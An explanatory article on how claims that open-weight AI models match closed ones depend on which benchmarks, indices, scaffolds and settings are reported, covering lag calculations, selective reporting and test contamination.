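# Selective benchmark reporting and claims that open models have caught up

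## What it means to say that an open model has caught up

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Developers, journalists and governments often state how far the best open models trail the frontier, meaning the best publicly available model at the time, and in 2026 careful sources gave very different answers. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had scored 55 on a widely used combined index, two points above three leading American models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

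Other sources found a clear gap but disagreed about its size, even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, put it 2.2 months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, put it about eight months behind. These figures could all be right, because "caught up" has several meanings and every version of the claim depends on which tests, settings and rival models somebody picked.

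### Models, tests and results tables

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, provides the files and a few lines of code for running them. Anyone who has the files can run the model on private machines, adapt it and keep it permanently. Calling a model "open" in this sense implies little else. Some developers forbid commercial use or attach other conditions, and K3.1 Pro has its own license.

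A model can also be closed at launch and opened days later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared when the earlier Kimi K3 had been on sale for only hours and its weights were still eleven days from release. Axios noted that nobody outside the company could yet inspect the model or run it independently.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Other benchmarks set practical tasks, such as repairing a program. For these, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats the cycle until the task is done or the budget runs out. Testers measure the budget in tokens, the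 fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. K3.1 Pro's settings are low, medium and max. A score therefore depends on the scaffold, effort setting and budget as well as the model.

When developers release a model, they normally publish a table or chart of results with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, including a few rivals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, opens with a chart of 14 evaluations. Independent testers use the same layout. The headings and notes deserve as much attention as the scores, because two honest testers can get different scores for the same model on the same test. CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives each model's effort setting in the column headings. In a note, CAISI explains that its scores on one software-repair benchmark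 tend to be lower than those others report, probably because of differences in scaffold, token budget and standing instructions.

### Three claims in one phrase

The narrowest meaning of "caught up" is an equal score on a named test. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a coding agent carries out by typing commands, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone with access to the three models can check these scores. But the test covers only one kind of work, and even there the answer depends on the rival, since K3.1 Pro is 7.5 points ahead of Astra and 0.7 behind Opus. Moonshot AI's more general claim that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" is much harder to test, because the company does not define how close counts as approaching.

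An equal combined score is a broader claim. The company Artificial Analysis merges the results of several evaluations into one number, its Intelligence Index, on which K3.1 Pro scored 55. Two models can tie on a combined score while differing on every test in it, since 90 and 40 have the same average as 65 and 65. Scores from different versions of the index are also hard to compare. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 54. By October, the newer GPT-6 Astra stood at 53 and K3.1 Pro at 55. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have got worse in that time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) notes that the evaluations behind the index change between versions, so the gap between open and closed models in April can't be compared directly with the gap in October.

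Ties on a combined score can also end quickly. By 4 December, six weeks after its launch, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By then, Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

The most demanding claim is a lag of zero. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it, so a lag of zero means that no closed model got there earlier. An open model that exactly ties the best closed model still has a lag equal to that closed model's age. If the closed model is two months old, the open model is two months behind even though their scores are equal.

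### Calculating the lag

Raschka works with another Artificial Analysis product, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over the years. The calculation starts from the open model's score, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had at least that score, and counts the days from then until the open model's weights became public. In symbols, if the open model has score *s* and its weights come out on day *r*, and if *f*(*s*) is the first day on which a public closed model scored *s* or more, then

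lag at release = *r* − *f*(*s*).

K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. Replacing *r* with a later date gives the lag on that date, which was 93 days on 3 December. The lag grew because another 29 days had passed without a better open model, although neither model had changed.

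According to the EconoTimes headline, K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level "within 93 days", although its weights were available after 64. Both numbers are correct, but they are easy to confuse. Customers of Moonshot AI's paid service had the model even earlier, on 23 October (day 52). A lag figure needs to include the date on which the count stops and the event that stops it.

The lag grows by a day every day and drops only when a better open model arrives, so it is always lowest in each cycle at release. If a new open leader arrives with a lag of 64 days and the next one arrives 60 days later, the average lag over that period is 64 + 60/2, or 94 days. Someone who quotes lags at release will therefore report a smaller gap than someone who uses the same scores but averages over the calendar.

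Raschka's lags at release for several well-known open models range from roughly two to six months: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Ergo is the leading American open model, with a score of 323. The lag is therefore about six months for the American leader and about three for the Chinese leader, Kimi K3.

All these lags are backward-looking, measuring how far into the past one must go to find a closed model as good as today's best open one. A forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to match today's closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, explains the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025. The gap of about 4.3 months is the backward-looking lag for January 2025 and the forward-looking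 lag for September 2024, when nobody could have known it.

On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. No open model had reached that score, so the length of the lag was not yet known. Reading "three months behind" as "open models will have this in three months" turns a measurement into a forecast, which assumes that open developers will repeat whatever the closed ones have just done. AISI's study found that the gap in hacking skill was narrower than in 2025, but it adds that this result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

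### Epoch AI's estimates

The longest-running series of estimates comes from the research group Epoch AI, which uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index. The index pools 41 benchmarks to put models on a single scale of general ability. It is meant to allow comparisons even though few models have been tested on every benchmark and older benchmarks become too easy to tell new models apart.

The method comes from school examinations. If enough pupils have sat more than one paper, an examiner can work out which papers were harder, and can then compare pupils who never sat the same one. Epoch AI estimates three quantities: the capability *C* of each model, the difficulty *D* of each benchmark, and a slope *α* that describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

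1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

which comes to one half when capability equals difficulty. A model gains more from doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. In the May 2026 data GPT-5 stood at 150.0, the open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023 (more exactly 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. The difference is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had switched from measuring the distance between two curves to averaging the lag day by day.

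How Epoch AI treats ties matters more than that extra month. Its May estimate counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. To count as level, the open model has to score higher in at least 5% of the simulations Epoch AI uses to estimate the uncertainty of its scores. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months instead of four. The lenient rule is reasonable because small differences may be noise, but it also makes it easier for a model to count as equal when its score is less certain.

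This kind of leniency probably explains part of a disagreement over Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. By that rating, the gap closed completely for a few weeks in 2024. Raschka, who uses a different index and makes no allowance for near-ties, puts the same model 71 days behind.

Epoch AI's later results cover particular skills and show wider gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding of 16 October 2026 that the best open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The four-month average covers many skills and an earlier period, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that a general figure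 is a poor guide to the gap on a particular task.

Epoch AI thinks its May estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and because developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. The second point applies to every estimate mentioned so far, since they all compare publicly available models.

### Why the size of the gap matters

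A small gap can save a buyer a lot of money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, though a buyer saves money only if the cheaper model can also do the buyer's own work. Policymakers also treat the gap as a measure of national standing. The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. The gap also affects which models governments should review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing closed models for cyber risk did not so far cover open ones, an omission that is easier to defend if open models are well behind. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use the lag to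 repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards, in models whose weights nobody can recall after release. Underestimating the lag may cause needless alarm, and overestimating it leaves defenders less time than they think.

Any such estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks, settings and rival model. A developer can make all three choices after seeing the scores, but a reader can check each of them. The choice of benchmarks alone changed the estimate for Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 from four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks to almost seven on its long simulated attacks. The settings include the scaffold, the effort level and the number of attempts. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, and allowing only one might have ranked the models differently. On the day of its launch, K3.1 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude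 Opus 5.5 on the same index, so whether it had caught up depended on which rival it was compared with.

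## Checking which benchmarks were reported

A results table contains only the tests that a developer chose to publish. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) note in *GardenBench* that developers can leave out weak results or write their own tests. Their example of the latter is BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic built and featured in the launch of Claude Fable 5. Outsiders cannot see unpublished scores, but they can see which tests are missing by comparing the table with the company's earlier tables and those of its rivals.

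### Finding the missing tests

The check takes four steps:

1. List every test in the release, with its version and subset. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are different tests.
2. List the tests that the developer reported for its previous model and the tests that its main rivals reported for theirs.
3. Mark every test that appears in the older or rival tables but not in the new one.
4. Look for scores on the missing tests from people outside the company.

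*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to list the reported benchmarks. It took every benchmark from the headline tables of five releases (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7) and noted the subset each developer had used. It then kept only the benchmarks that at least two releases cited, because it aimed to find tests that the industry relies on. Someone checking a parity claim should also keep the benchmarks that only one release cited, because these may happen to suit that developer's model.

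Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard tests in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3. The selection also differed from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four tests, which is a reasonable suspicion, but only scores on those tests could confirm it. Both companies sell closed models, so this kind of selection is not limited to open developers. Chan adds that specific claims about scores are "almost always correct" but that the headlines built on them mislead.

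Outside scores are easier to find than they used to be. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a collection that held 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in June 2026. It leans toward English-language benchmarks and the largest models, which makes it useful for checking parity claims. But it covers less than 3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so many searches will find no score.

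When a search succeeds, both models' scores should come from the same tester. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while outside researchers got 65.22% with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. Comparing an outsider's score for one model with a developer's own score for another could create or hide a gap of that size.

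If every developer has dropped a test, it has probably become too easy. A missing test is more suspicious if the developer reported it for its last model, rivals still report it, and an outside tester finds that the new model trails on it. If no outside scores exist, readers can only work out a range for the number of tests the new model leads on. For example, if a release covers 12 of the 20 tests that rivals report, and the new model leads on 9 of those 12, it leads on between 9 and 17 of the 20.

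### Why an empty cell proves little

Most of the possible scores are missing for every developer. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects developer-reported scores in a data set called WildScores, which has 354 rows, each for a model at a particular setting, and 148 columns, each for a benchmark. It contains 5,371 of the 52,392 possible scores, or 10.3%, which is about 15 per row. Lin and Lin had already removed benchmarks with fewer than fifteen entries and then rows with fewer than five scores, so the original record was probably even emptier.

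Independent testers leave gaps too. Lin and Lin also used a grid from Artificial Analysis, which chooses its own tests and has no model to promote. Although the grid covered only 14 benchmarks, its 605 rows were just 64.2% full. A score can be missing because the test is newer than the model, because the model cannot read images, or because models already score near 100% on the test. Cost also matters, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a project that spent $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks.

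Developers also report few of the same tests outside a small core. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked for its sample of 56 benchmarks in eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. No release used more than two of them, and in most releases one was a version of MMLU. With so little overlap, even a developer with nothing to hide would be likely to omit any given test.

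Missing scores leave room for selective reporting. Lin and Lin matched each benchmark with the one whose description was most similar. For the median pair, only 36% of the models with a score on one benchmark also had a score on the other. A developer could run two similar mathematics tests and publish only the better result, and the omission would not stand out.

Statistical methods cannot yet establish how often researchers report benchmarks selectively. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard correction for selective data to an archive of published machine-learning results. The correction estimates whether researchers tend to report a score when it is better than their other results would predict. The estimated correlation was +0.87 for one pair of image-recognition benchmarks, which suggests that they do, but −0.90 for machine translation, which suggests the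 opposite. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate reached its limit of plus or minus one, a known sign that the data cannot support the calculation. A reliable estimate needs a factor that affects whether researchers report a score but not the score itself. Conference page limits and benchmark release dates are possibilities.

Lin and Lin likewise say that they cannot tell why scores are missing from WildScores, but they simulated what selection might do. They took a nearly complete grid of scores for 30 older models, hid three quarters of the entries, and ranked the models from what remained. When they hid entries at random, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their original rank. When high scores were much more likely to be kept, models moved 5.0 places, and when low scores were more likely to be kept, they moved 6.6. Selection therefore made the ranking less accurate, but when high scores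 were favored, as they might be in a press release, missing data alone accounted for most of the error.

One remedy is to use every comparable score available, which seems to help a little. Lin and Lin ranked models using ten tests from an old Artificial Analysis index, then using the full WildScores pool, and checked how well each ranking predicted results on tests they had set aside. The average rank correlation was 0.765 with the ten tests and 0.802 with the full pool. When they excluded 38 benchmarks on which developers might have used different versions or settings, the gain shrank to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons.

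### The lag on public and private tests

Unreported benchmarks matter most if they would have shown a different gap. The best-known evidence that they might is *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks. It estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

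Most benchmarks in the analysis have a threshold every 5 percentage points, starting at 5%. Each data point is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model crossing it, dated to the open model's release. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of those thresholds counts. The analysis has about 110 points and fits one smooth curve to those from public benchmarks and another to those from private benchmarks.

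The threshold method produces longer lags than the calculation in the previous section, even from identical scores. Suppose closed models reach 32% in January, 37% in April and 42% in July, and an open model reaches 42% in October. By the earlier definition, the open model lags by three months, because a closed model first reached that score in July. By the threshold method, it closes three gaps at once: nine months at 30%, six at 35% and three at 40%. The average is six months. When a commenter on the analysis objected to a data point that put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, the authors explained that the gap at that threshold had lasted ten months, although the model was less far behind. The effect is probably stronger on benchmarks that test few open models, since each new model then crosses more thresholds at once. If private benchmarks test fewer open models, that alone would lengthen the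 lag measured on them.

Patchy coverage can also make the measured gap too long, if nobody tested the open model that really crossed a threshold first. The authors had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether the models in each pair were plausibly the first to cross, and reject the data point if a missing model would have changed the gap much. They overruled it in several cases, always to accept a point it had rejected. They had no comparable score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract puzzles. They agreed with a commenter that an official result of around 40% to 52% would add new data points, with gaps of about five months to some closed models and eight or nine months to others, and said that scores like this could affect the results.

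The quality of the scores also differs between the two groups. Claude Opus 4.7 checked who had run each benchmark, and the authors lightly edited its findings. Six of the 17 had a single independent tester who ran every model in the same way:

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, comparable runs | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR Time Horizons |
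| Mostly so, with a reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
| Largely self-reported or not comparable | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | none |

The weakest data are all from public tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, every open model that was first to cross a threshold did so with a score that the authors had added by hand from public or self-reported sources. If developers report their own models' scores under favorable settings, open models will seem to cross thresholds too early on such tests. The lag measured on public tests would then be too short even if no developer had trained on the questions. Part of the difference between public and private tests may therefore come from using developers' scores rather than independent ones.

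Four of the eight "private" benchmarks were not equally private for all developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. When closed models are tested on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, the questions go to their developers' own servers, while open models usually run on machines that belong to other companies. Any leak of this kind would raise closed models' scores and make them appear to reach a given score earlier, which would overstate the gap between closed and open models.

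Two other biases would overstate the gap. The first model to cross a threshold often had a lucky run, and a benchmark that tests more closed models than open ones gives closed models more chances to be lucky. Open models may also perform slightly worse when outside hosts run them than when their developers do. The figure of 8 to 10 months is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the gap on these private tests. The authors nevertheless suspect, though they label this as speculation, that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

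### Explaining the difference

Open models might look better on public tests than on private ones because of which tests people chose, because developers trained on the public questions, or because open models are weaker at the skills that private tests measure. A buyer can correct for an odd choice of tests by adding others. If developers trained on the questions, the score is unreliable even if the buyer adds similar tests. If open models are weaker at some skills, the buyer only needs to look at the relevant skills.

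In the 17-benchmark analysis, researchers chose the tests, not developers, so selective press releases cannot explain the whole difference. But the public and private tests do not cover the same subjects. The lag was longest in reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data cannot show whether open models do badly on these tests because they involve reasoning or because they are private.

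Isolating the effect of training requires public and private questions that are alike in everything else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends pairing each public task with a private counterpart of the same kind and difficulty, and running both under the same conditions. For a model *m*,

inflation(*m*) = score of *m* on the public tasks − score of *m* on the matched private tasks.

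If the private tasks are harder than the public ones, every model's public score will seem inflated. Checking a parity claim therefore requires subtracting the closed model's gap between public and private scores from the open model's, which cancels out any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison of 20 models in which some public scores exceeded their matched private scores by as much as 16 percentage points. It warns against using that figure to correct scores on other tests, since it was the largest gap in a single study.

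Where scores on public and private questions can be compared, they do not show that open models gain more from the public ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, Google's 5.2 and Anthropic's 4.8. Open models scored 3.8 points higher, though Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 lower. OpenAI's average lead over open models was therefore 4.6 points larger on the public half than on the private half, the opposite of the usual suspicion. The groups were small and uneven, and *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to keep monitoring the gap, not as evidence of training on the test.

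*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, found almost no difference between ability estimates from its public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing much better on the public questions. The comparison could have missed an advantage that every model shared equally, because it would look the same as the public questions being easier, but such an advantage would not affect the gap between open and closed models.

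Both results come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so developers had probably had little time to train on the public questions, whereas older tests have had years to leak. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied two detection methods to small models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, using three established public tests. Most of the model families showed signs of earlier exposure to at least some of the tests, with Google's Gemma 3 the main exception. The paper calls these signals suggestive, not definitive, because nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training data. It also looked for exposure to the practice questions that test makers publish for training, which developers are allowed to use. All the models have open weights, so the results don't show whether closed models had similar exposure.

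Training on public tests is therefore a plausible reason for part of the difference, but there is little direct evidence that open developers do it more than closed ones. Both the public and private results show the lag shrinking until January 2025 and then growing. This shared pattern is easier to trust because the two sets have no benchmarks in common and their scores come from different sources.

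### A test for strategic reporting

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting across the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's index uses the same method. Google DeepMind funded the work, and its models were among those in the data.

If developers train for certain benchmarks or report only the ones on which their models do well, models should seem more capable on reported benchmarks than on unreported ones. The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had been run on the most models.

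The paper estimated every model's ability twice, once from the reported benchmarks and once from the other group. Putting both estimates on a common scale requires one benchmark to appear in both groups, so the paper repeated the comparison with each benchmark in that role and averaged the results. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.12 units equals about 2.6 months of progress. The paper gives the difference as a sixth of a year, which fits the faster pace of 0.69 units a year that it found after April 2024.

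To test whether chance could produce a difference that large, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark and repeated the calculation. Depending on the shared benchmark, between 10% and 37% of the random divisions gave a difference at least as large. The average was 22%, and a result usually counts as significant only if this share is below 5%. Nine or ten benchmarks are too few to average out the ordinary differences between tests.

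The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the test could have missed. If the random differences follow a bell curve and 22% of them reach 0.12 units, the measured difference would have had to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units to count as significant, depending on whether the 22% includes differences in both directions. That is four to five and a half months of progress. For the test to detect an effect four times out of five, the true effect would have to be about six to eight months. The test could easily have missed an advantage of three or four months on reported benchmarks, which is as large as most estimates of open models' lag.

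The design also limits what the result shows about open models. The 0.12 units is an average over all models, so it does not show whether open developers gained more or less than closed ones. One published score from one company put a benchmark in the reported group for every company, even those that had left it out. Many of the scores came from Epoch AI's own runs or outside leaderboards, where a developer cannot hide a bad result. The reported group also includes FrontierMath, which is private, so the division between reported and unreported benchmarks does not match the one between public and private tests.

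Within those limits, the result still makes an industry-wide distortion of a year or more unlikely. Ho and colleagues also re-estimated the pace of progress 100 times, removing benchmarks at random each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Broad trends based on dozens of benchmarks therefore seem to hold when some are missing, but claims that open models have caught up usually rely on far fewer benchmarks.

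### Relying on one index

Readers of a combined index depend on its maker's choice of tests, even though the maker chooses them in advance and runs them on every model. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), a June 2026 post on the blog of the company Doubleword, showed how much this choice matters. It plotted the lag of open models behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026.

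Dborin, the company's founder, offered the date half-jokingly, then repeated the exercise with all 18 measures available from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was almost constant over the whole period, at just under five months. Most of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag on one index had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The lag had grown moderately on most of the other measures. When 3 December came, the lag on a related index was 93 days by Raschka's count.

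The average of 18 also gives extra weight to skills that are measured more than once. Four of the 18 measures are themselves combined indices, and there are two versions each of a mathematics contest, a customer-service test and a test of command-line work. Lin and Lin measured the effect of such duplication by adding four exact copies of one benchmark to WildScores and ranking its 354 models again. With simple averaging, models moved 5.9 places on average, and the largest move was 127. Real indices contain milder duplication. For example, one leaderboard for image understanding averages eight tests, one of which takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from another.

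A new version of an index can also change the gap between open and closed models while the models stay the same. The gap on an index is the weighted average of the closed model's lead on each test. Suppose half the weight is on a test where both models score near the maximum, so the lead is almost zero, and the other half is on a test where the closed model leads by 12 points. The gap is about 6 points. If the index's maker drops the easy test and gives its weight to the hard one, the gap becomes 12 points.

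Something similar happened in 2026. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its index. It replaced three tests with newer versions, removed one that no longer separated the best models, and shifted weight toward long practical tasks. The scores of five models show the effect:

| Model | April 2026 | June 2026, version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
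| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open) | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Kimi K2.6 went from 6 points behind GPT-5.5 to 12 in the new version of the index. In its April launch note, Artificial Analysis had presented the 6-point gap as a sign of how open models were progressing alongside closed ones. Neither figure is wrong. The new version gives more weight to tasks where GPT-5.5 had a larger lead over the open models, and a shift toward coding might have narrowed the gap instead. Kimi K2.6 stayed 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because both models lost the same number of points.

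Stating the gap in months solves only part of the problem. If a new version just stretched or lowered the scale, the lag would stay the same, since it depends only on how the models rank. An earlier revision, version 4.0, lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, which need not have affected the lag. But new tests can also change the ranking. Kimi K2.6 was two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and one point behind in June. A change like that can alter which closed model counts as the first to have reached an open model's score.

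The index had changed again by November. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1. Only four are revised versions of evaluations in June's index, and together they carry 45% of the weight. Determining whether the gap narrowed between June and November requires scores for both generations of models from the same version of the index.

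## Checking scaffolds, effort settings and numbers of attempts

Two scores on the same version of a test can come from different experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using software adapted to OpenAI's models, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the same model scored 70.3% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, uses to compare developers.

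Before comparing two scores, a reader should check that eight things match:

| What must match | Where to look | Signs of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Notes under the results table, methods appendix | One score comes from a commercial product, the other from a research tool |
| Tools | Row labels such as "with tools" or "with search" | One model could search the web or run code and the other could not |
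| System prompt (standing instructions) | Evaluation code or appendix | The code gives different models different instructions |
| Token budget or step limit | Notes, the benchmark's own rules | Many runs stop before the task is finished |
| Effort setting | Column headings, or a suffix such as "high" or "max" after the model's name | Different suffixes, or very different token counts |
| Number of attempts | Notes, or phrases such as "within four attempts" and "majority vote" | One score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds |
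| Scoring rule | The benchmark's paper, notes on grading | A different grader, or a different number of tasks |
| Hosting | An independent tester's methods section | Empty or cut-off answers, or a published score that nobody can reproduce |

Some of these differences hardly matter on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Each program worded the prompt differently, and they had three different defaults for how random the answers are. When Epoch AI varied the wording and the randomness in tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

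A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator counts problems it didn't run. OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of those 477 problems would score only 66.8% on the full 500 if the missing 23 counted as failures.

### One model in several scaffolds

On agent tests, the scaffold (also called a harness) often affects scores more than anything else in the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the two models' scores in three scaffolds ranged from about 55% to 72%. The models' ranges overlap, so a developer could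 show either one ahead by comparing its score in its best scaffold with the other's score in its worst.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives similar examples from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a common scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. In another comparison, adding just one search assistant to the scaffold reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5, an open model.

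It is less clear whether the scaffold's effect shrinks as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists software repair scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers two models and fewer scaffolds, so the comparison is weak evidence for a trend. Epoch AI also thinks that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If that is right, the choice of scaffold will usually affect the open model in a comparison more than the closed one.

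*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled experiment, found no such simple pattern. Starace published the study plan beforehand, then tested five closed models on 139 general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. The first had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tools.

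On the harder questions, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's three models, the strongest gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The alternating scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. Each model's gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and a small one such as GPT-5.5's could be mostly chance. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and the gaps may be different at the settings developers use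 in their releases.

Chance is a bigger problem in small experiments. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. GPT-4o solved 66.7% of the tasks in its best scaffold and 40% in its worst, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs without changing anything, its score went from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. However, the scaffold that alternates between thinking and acting was the worst for all three models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

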